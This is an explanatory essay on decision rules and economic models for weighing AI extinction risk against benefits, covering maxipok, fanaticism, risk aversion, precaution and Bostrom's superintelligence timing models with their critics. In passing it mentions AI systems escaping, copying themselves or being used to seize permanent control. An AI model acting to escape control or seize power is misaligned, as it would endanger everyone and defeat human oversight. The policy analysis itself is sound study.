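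Even people who count future generations may overestimate how many there will be. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, preventing extinction may not be overwhelmingly important, even if the future could be vast and the risks are severe. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, forever, it would survive for five more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average to six, a gain of only one century. Reaching a figure like Pettigrew's requires assuming that the danger will almost disappear once humanity gets through a perilous period.

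### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used reasoning like Parfit's to propose a rule of thumb he called "maxipok". *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from Forethought, which researches the long-term future, restates the rule as saying that a person who wants to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom had written earlier that for utilitarians who are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

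In the made-up case, the company has a 99 percent chance of an OK outcome if it releases the technology and a 100 percent chance if it doesn't. Under Bostrom's rule it should hold back, and the benefit of 10 doesn't affect the decision.

Bostrom applied this reasoning to the speed of technological development in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He accepted that each year of delay in settling space would waste resources that could support enormous numbers of people. But those resources will last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1 percent of them. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The tradeoff is quite different if only people now alive count, a case he examined in a 2026 paper.

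Bostrom's rule ignores how good an OK outcome is. *Against Maxipok*, published by Forethought, gives an example in which the world's governments could form a single strong government. This would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If survival without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the present arrangement has an expected value of 99 and the world government has a value of 95. The rule still favours the world government because it removes the risk of extinction.

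In their essay, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) trace the fault to an assumption that futures fall into two groups, one close to the best possible and one close to worthless. If that were true, only the chance of landing in the better group would be worth changing. But early decisions, such as which values developers build into powerful AI, might permanently determine how good a surviving civilisation is.

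Bostrom's definition covers part of this, since it counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. A tyranny that destroyed 90 percent of the future's value would surely qualify. The boundary is awkward, though, because under the rule a loss slightly too small to be drastic counts as no loss at all.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

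Anyone who follows expected value when the stakes are this large can end up ignoring everything except remote possibilities. Häggström points out that some of Bostrom's estimates of the future population are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ probability of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a story. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with a probability of 99.9 percent. He keeps offering new exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and she dies that night.

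Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. If it is reckless, then for any certain good, however great, and any chance, however small, that chance of a large enough good is better. If it is timid, then at some point no increase in a prize makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. If it is intransitive, then A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Ranking gambles by expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit, for example if each extra happy life adds as much value as the one before.

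One way to be timid is to set an upper limit on value. But then helping people today could matter less because a great deal of good had already happened somewhere else. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would be trivial just because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, but the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose an official ignores chances of less than one in a million, and a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance of melting down each year. She has to take the yearly risk seriously, but if she considers each day separately, the chance is about one in 36 million, and she can ignore it every day the reactor runs.

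In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) prefers to accept the reckless result. In his test case, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into a kind of computer that might support infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Her donation could have a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is strongly against funding the research, but he argues that intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study he cites, many people judged an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than an operation with no risk.

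Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. If one gamble is better than another, it should presumably stay better when all the stakes double. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to either give up that principle or allow an imperceptible difference in probability to outweigh any difference in the stakes. He adds that rejecting fanaticism can make the right choice today depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Other philosophers have disputed this last argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

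Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but many people may still accept them rather than let a child die for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance. They do not face that choice in most of the dispute about AI. Aaronson set 2 percent as the highest extinction risk he would accept, and Häggström puts the actual risk at 10 percent or more. Both figures are judgments that others reject, but someone who ignores every chance below one in a million would still have to consider a 2 percent chance. Critics who dismiss concern about AI as a bet on tiny probabilities first need to show that the risk is that small.

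### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Someone who doesn't think 600 understates the loss might still reject the release in the made-up case because she dislikes gambling with so much. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for such people in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

Pettigrew illustrates risk aversion with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which is 50 on average. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but it seems reasonable for her to want to be sure of seeing something.

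In Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is a function r, which converts the probability of doing better into a weight. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². An even chance then has a weight of a quarter, so the second reserve is worth 25 species to Sheila, and she chooses the first.

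In the made-up case, the good outcome has a probability of 0.99 and a weight of 0.99², or 0.9801. The remaining 0.0199 goes to the catastrophe, so a 1 percent chance counts as about 2 percent. Releasing the technology is now worth 0.9801 × 10 − 0.0199 × 600, or about −2.1, so the company should not release it.

This caution is moderate. Setting r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of the worst outcome, however small that chance is. The company would still release the technology if the catastrophe counted as a loss of less than about 490. Large prizes can also still dominate the decision. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize counts as one in a trillion, but as Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough prize makes up for that unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

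Pettigrew argues that a person who fears bad outcomes might work to hasten extinction rather than prevent it, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. He considers a long happy future, a long miserable one, early extinction, and a middling future that is by far the most likely. He assumes that the misery would be as bad as the happiness would be good. He gives the long happy future a one-in-a-million chance and the long miserable one a one-in-a-billion chance. A charity that works for a long happy future slightly raises the chances of both, since the long future it helps secure may turn out miserable, but it raises the chance of the happy one three times as much.

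Expected value favors supporting the charity, but a risk-averse weighting can reverse that. With r(p) = p², the one-in-a-million chance of the happy future counts as one in a trillion, while the one-in-a-billion chance of the miserable future counts as about two in a billion. The misery therefore gets about 2,000 times the weight of the happiness, although it is a thousand times less likely. Under this weighting, the donor would do better to support a charity that works for a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew finds the same result for any r(p) = pⁿ with n greater than 1.5. An n of 1.5 is about as cautious as preferring 35 species for certain to an even chance of 100.

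Pettigrew suggests that even people who like risk may have to choose cautiously on behalf of others. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where a fall would injure everyone. Five would want to go on and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a person who chooses for others should give more weight to the cautious among them when someone could suffer serious harm.

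Few readers will accept the conclusion about humanity. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew expects many people to take the result as a sign that the argument's moral assumptions are wrong, and he remains agnostic. Buchak used her own theory differently in a 2019 lecture, arguing that if a fixed sum of money could either reduce the risk of extinction or improve the health of people alive now, it should go towards preventing extinction. But she put present health ahead of improving the chances of a wonderful distant future.

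Pettigrew's result also depends on the assumption that efforts to prolong humanity's future make a miserable future more likely. A cautious donor could support work that reduces the risks of both extinction and lasting misery, such as making it harder for anyone to use AI to seize permanent control. A developer can't use the argument to excuse a dangerous release, since the technology might cause the misery that a cautious person fears most.

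### The precautionary principle

Buchak's theory, like expected value, requires probabilities. Supporters of precaution want people to act before they have reliable ones.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had called warnings of extinction from AI "fearmongering". Wrongly dismissing such a danger could be far worse than investigating it needlessly, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it, the reverse of Thierer and More's rule.

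Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. For 8 billion people, that limit would still mean 800 expected deaths, and Price does not specify whether it applies to a release, a year or the whole development of AI. His principle is more useful for deciding which dangers to study than for deciding what to do about them. Investigating a remote danger takes few resources, but if a ban would lead to many deaths, the case for putting the burden on one side is weaker.

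Official versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rules out a bad excuse for inaction but requires very little. Stronger versions require action against any possible serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the action is expensive.

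Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), accepted the weak versions of the precautionary principle but objected that the strong ones forbid every option. A government that applied a strong version to nuclear power would ban it because a reactor might melt down. It would then have to ban the replacement coal plants because of air pollution and climate change, and forbid the resulting power cuts because they could kill hospital patients. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They notice a vivid or unfamiliar danger more readily than the harm from leaving things as they are.

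The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the precautionary principle by limiting it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash, so under maximin he should take the tedious job.

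Gardiner borrowed three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls for when people should focus on the worst case: they have no reliable estimate of the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options include outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the worst case must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a far-fetched disaster. The New Yorker's case doesn't meet the first two conditions, because he knows flying is safe and he cares a lot about the job.

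These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection, but two difficulties remain. First, a healthy, comfortable person might care little about what advanced AI could add to their life, while a patient whose only hope is a new medicine would care a great deal. If the condition about gains has to hold for everyone, the principle will rarely apply to a technology that promises cures. Second, where all the conditions hold, few people would have favoured the gamble anyway.

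Sunstein later proposed his own version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argued that officials should count an unlikely catastrophe at its full expected value, including the harm that follows from it, such as panic and economic collapse. They may also pay for a margin of safety, much as a household pays $500 to insure a $300,000 house against a one-in-1,000 chance of destruction, when the expected loss is $300. Sunstein wanted officials to choose the cheapest precaution that works and to count the new dangers it creates. This approach avoids forbidding everything, but it leaves the size of the margin to judgment, and people often disagree about how large it should be.

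The rules differ most when holding back is also dangerous. Suppose the new technology would prevent an engineered plague that otherwise has a 0.8 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The table gives each rule's verdict in the original case and in this one.

| Rule | If holding back is safe | If holding back carries a 0.8 percent chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Release (3.9 against 0) | Release (3.9 against −4.8) |
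| Bostrom's rule | Hold back (100% against 99%) | Hold back (99.2% against 99%) |
| Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p² | Hold back (0 against −2.1) | Release (−2.1 against −9.6) |
| Maximin | Hold back | No verdict, since the worst outcomes are equal |
| Strong precautionary principle | Hold back | Forbids both |

Including the plague reverses the result of Buchak's theory, and maximin and the strong precautionary principle no longer give useful guidance. Bostrom's rule still favours holding back, but only by 0.2 percentage points. It would favour release if the chance of the plague were 1.2 percent instead of 0.8. Few people could estimate the dangers of a new technology that precisely.

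### When the estimate itself may be wrong

The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusing nitrogen nuclei with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered, so the reaction should die out. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach. They still wanted more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", as quoted by Häggström.

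They were right about the atmosphere, but physicists at the same laboratory later seriously underestimated the power of a bomb. They predicted that the Castle Bravo test in 1954 would produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 because of a contribution from one form of lithium that they had overlooked. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

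Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to argue that a calculated probability depends on the calculation being right. Suppose a report finds that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The true chance also includes the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

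Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the roughly one in a billion from the case where the report is sound. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

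Assuming that only one report in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A paper can also be wrong without anyone retracting it. The mistake may be in the arithmetic, the model of the particular situation or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin, for example, estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, roughly a hundredth of the real figure, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

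Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, provide a modern test. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars still exist. Based on such evidence, one influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

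That analysis needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far greater than the risk it was meant to measure. The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the Earth intact whether such disasters were impossible or merely hadn't happened here. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found an even lower risk, under one in a trillion a year.

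The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider, a still more powerful machine near Geneva, was that it might create a black hole. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this with a series of arguments, each covering the possibility that the one before was wrong. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar black holes produced by cosmic rays. If it also lost its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

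Their paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford; nobody can be that confident in an argument. Ord and colleagues praised the safety work but thought it should not be the final word. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought anyone relying on a figure that low should justify it.

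The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is the most doubtful number in their method. In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, lowering that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total risk to only about two in a billion. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and a physicist may have other reasons to think a disaster unlikely. But she then has to state those reasons so that others can check whether they contain the same mistake.

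Critics have also objected that the method would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the remaining 10 percent raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

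The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two teams that use the same theory or data are not independent, because they may share the same error. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. If a theory also predicts smaller accidents, people can check those predictions against the record of such accidents.

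The possibility of a flaw in the reasoning matters most when someone claims that a risk is extremely small. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10 percent, a flaw could move the figure in either direction, so the possibility of one gives no general reason to raise it. A developer who put the chance at one in a billion would be making a claim about the reliability of its safety argument as well as about its technology. OpenAI made a much weaker claim in its technical report when it released GPT-4 in 2023. As Häggström recounts, the company judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" gathering resources and copying itself without human help, and added that the risks needed further research.

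## Models that weigh extinction risk against the gains from advanced AI

Several researchers have tried to estimate the highest extinction risk that the benefits of advanced AI could justify. Their answers range from about 2 percent to 97 percent. Each model takes the danger of AI as given, so the researchers disagree mainly about which benefits count, how quickly those benefits lose value as people get more of them, and whether future generations matter.

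### Jones's planner

The economist Charles Jones presents the simplest of these models in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In it, a planner decides on everyone's behalf how long to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, and there is a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Both the growth and the danger stop when the planner switches it off.

If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and T the number of years, consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival falls to e^(−δT). The planner wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by u(c), the value of a year of life at consumption c. One more year of AI makes people richer by g but puts their whole lives at risk with probability δ. The planner should therefore stop when

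u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

Here u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Economists estimate this ratio from choices such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work, and put it at roughly 6 in the United States. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the left side rises, and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

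How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Economists commonly use all three values below.

| When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| One quarter (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| One eighth (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

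The first planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. The third stops after less than two and a half years, although AI is equally productive and dangerous in both cases. The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If it were 2 percent instead of 1, the right side would be 5, which is already below 6, so none of the three planners would switch the AI on.

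Even unlimited wealth would not change the cautious planners' minds much. With γ = 2, if a year of life today is worth 6 units, a year with infinite consumption is worth only 7. The planner would therefore accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 1 in 7, about 14 percent, to move everyone to infinite consumption at once. With γ = 1, the value of a year of life has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption could justify almost any risk.

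### What longer lives add

Markus' Academy (2023) summarises a May 2023 Princeton lecture in which Jones presented two models. His work also considers that AI might reduce deaths from disease. If it does, even the cautious planners accept a much higher risk of extinction.

A simple example shows why. Suppose AI doesn't make anyone richer but halves the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Suppose the planner values each future year 1 percent less than the year before. A life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 units without AI and 1/(0.005 + 0.01) ≈ 67 units with it. The planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25 percent, whatever the value of γ.

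Somebody who expects AI mainly to produce more goods should tolerate much less extinction risk than somebody who expects it to cure cancer. A rich person gets little from a second car, but an extra healthy year at 90 may be worth as much to her as a year at 40. The medical benefit also consists of years of life, as does the loss from extinction.

In both models, the planner can use AI or stop, but can't make it safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause. He added a correction in August 2025 because his code had sometimes settled on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause was worthwhile in some cases where it originally was not.

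In a 2025 paper on AI safety spending, Jones pointed out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Even someone who ignores future generations could therefore justify spending a great deal on AI safety, if the money reduces the risk.

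### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Jones's planner gains mostly wealth, or a modest number of extra years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers a much larger medical benefit. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to arrive. He adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the interests of future generations for another paper.

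Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. She might die on the operating table, but without surgery the disease will kill her. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. A world without superintelligence isn't safe either, he argues, because about 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

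His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would develop treatments for ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

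(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, without improving them, the limit would be 33 percent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

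The figure of 97 percent therefore depends almost entirely on an end to ageing, and on everyone benefiting from it. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. If 1 percent of people lived another 1,400 years and everyone else another 40, the average would be about 54 years. The acceptable risk would fall to 25 percent, but 99 percent of people would be running that risk for no gain in lifespan.

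### How long to wait for safety

Few people propose giving up advanced AI forever, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. In this model, safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. The best moment to launch is when another year's safety progress would save fewer expected years of life than the deaths during that year would take away. If k is the rate at which the risk shrinks, this happens when the risk falls to

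(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the formula gives 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes about eight months to fall to that level. Selected waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the pattern.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
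| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is best when safety progress is either very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because people die while waiting for very little improvement. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, when the starting risk is high. A reader who rebuilt the model found a misprint in one result, which the table above leaves out. With a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the reader found that the wait should be about 31 years instead of 14.

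These waiting times also depend on a simplification that exaggerates the harm of a short delay. The model gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, 1 in 40 each year, because people have 40 years left on average. In a world of 8 billion, that would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population, because most people alive today are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away.

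The gap between the model's death rate and the real one affects whether waiting another year would save lives. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a year of research would cut it by a tenth. Waiting that year lowers the chance of killing 8 billion people by two percentage points, which saves 160 million lives in expectation. That is fewer than the 200 million deaths a year in the model but far more than the 62 million that actually occur. Using the real death rate, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be slightly shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The 97 percent limit doesn't change, because it depends on how many years people have left and not on when they die.

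### Impatience and risk aversion

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by accounting for the fact that many people care less about benefits the further away they are. If each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 of today's years, and the original 40 are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

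Someone this impatient will also want a better life sooner. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises again to 72 percent, and the best waiting times become shorter. Making life thousands of times better changes these results little further, because the main concern is then to survive until the good years begin.

People may also value their eight-hundredth year less than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this with a γ of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of consumption. A doubled lifespan is then worth about 1.67 times as much, so a person would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning before taking the gamble. The table shows how each addition to the model changes the best time to wait when safety improves by 10 percent a year.

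| Model | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less each year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

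Risk aversion has a much smaller effect here than in Jones's model, mainly because γ is only 0.26. Bostrom takes that value from health economics studies of how people value length of life. Those studies are relevant to a choice between ten more years and twenty, but their respondents have presumably never had to think about living for centuries.

The exaggerated death rate also matters less once the model includes impatience and a better life, because most of the reason to hurry is then to reach the better life sooner, and less of it is to avoid deaths during the wait. In the third row of the table, replacing the exaggerated rate with the real one changes the best wait at a 20 percent risk from zero to a little over two years.

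### Reaching the capability fast and then pausing

In the models so far, safety research always progresses at the same rate. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after developers build the first system capable of becoming a superintelligence. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. The easiest problems will soon run out, so progress will slow again.

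In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 percent a year for the five years before the system exists. It then falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause after the system is ready is about nine months if the starting risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

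If the people in charge can also shorten the first stage, it may be better to hurry through it. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years of slow progress, build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom compares this to a ship that sails quickly to the harbour and then docks slowly.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeatedly recommends pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, which are the points at which it assumes safety progress would slow down. The recommendations follow closely from that assumption. If the period of rapid progress lasted five years, the best pause would often be about five years too. The model gives a good reason to pause while research on a finished system is going well, but no independent evidence that the pause should be short.

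The plan also assumes that the danger begins only when the developers launch the system. If an unreleased system could escape or be stolen, the pause would itself be dangerous, and building the system early would bring that danger forward. Bostrom allows for part of this with a scenario in which the general death rate doubles once such systems exist. The higher death rate shortens many of the best pauses, but it could also be a reason not to build the system so soon.

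His last model adds safety tests. Developers don't know the starting risk and consider seven values, from 1 percent to 99 percent, equally likely. They run a test each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20 percent of the time, so a dangerous system can easily pass once, but a very dangerous one will keep failing. The best policy is to launch after enough good results and to keep working after bad ones.

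Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers no longer hold back systems that repeatedly pass. Testing raises expected welfare, as Bostrom measures it, in both scenarios. But even 11.5 percent is a very high chance of killing everyone. Bostrom also says that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

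He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, move the work to secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. A pause by a leading company worries him least because it ends when a competitor catches up, though he notes that leading companies are now only a few months ahead.

### The old and the young

A population-wide average hides a conflict between people of different ages. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young and comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

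In his basic model, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, the gap between old and young is very large. An 80-year-old who expects to live eight more years should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 54 percent. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence would bring, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. If the risk started at 20 percent, she would do best to wait two decades or more, until her own chance of dying had begun to climb, so the eight-month wait suits neither her nor the 80-year-old.

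Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would probably favour an earlier launch. The view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that later years add little, favours a later launch, because old people would gain much less from it and young people could lose the normal lifespan they expect. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

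### What the calculation leaves out

Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that the paper ignores future generations, whose fate he cares about and who were central to Bostrom's earlier work.

The best delay under Bostrom's formula depends heavily on what one values. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future would replace the ordinary death rate with the annual chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1 percent, and AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years.

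Even a little concern for later generations would lead people to wait much longer and face less risk. The reader who found the misprint also calculated that, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, people who gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

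Häggström also objects that the paper counts people's welfare instead of what they want. He expects that most people would think it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey, and a commenter on the forum pointed to one that complicates his claim, in which people who were asked directly did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. But someone can refuse to gamble her own life and her children's lives without thinking extinction uniquely bad. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

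Another forum critic, Jan Kulveit, applied this point to the surgery analogy. A surgeon normally asks what the patient wants, but in Bostrom's calculation a planner decides when to operate by adding up years of life. A third commenter noted that a failed operation leaves the patient's children alive, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill them too.

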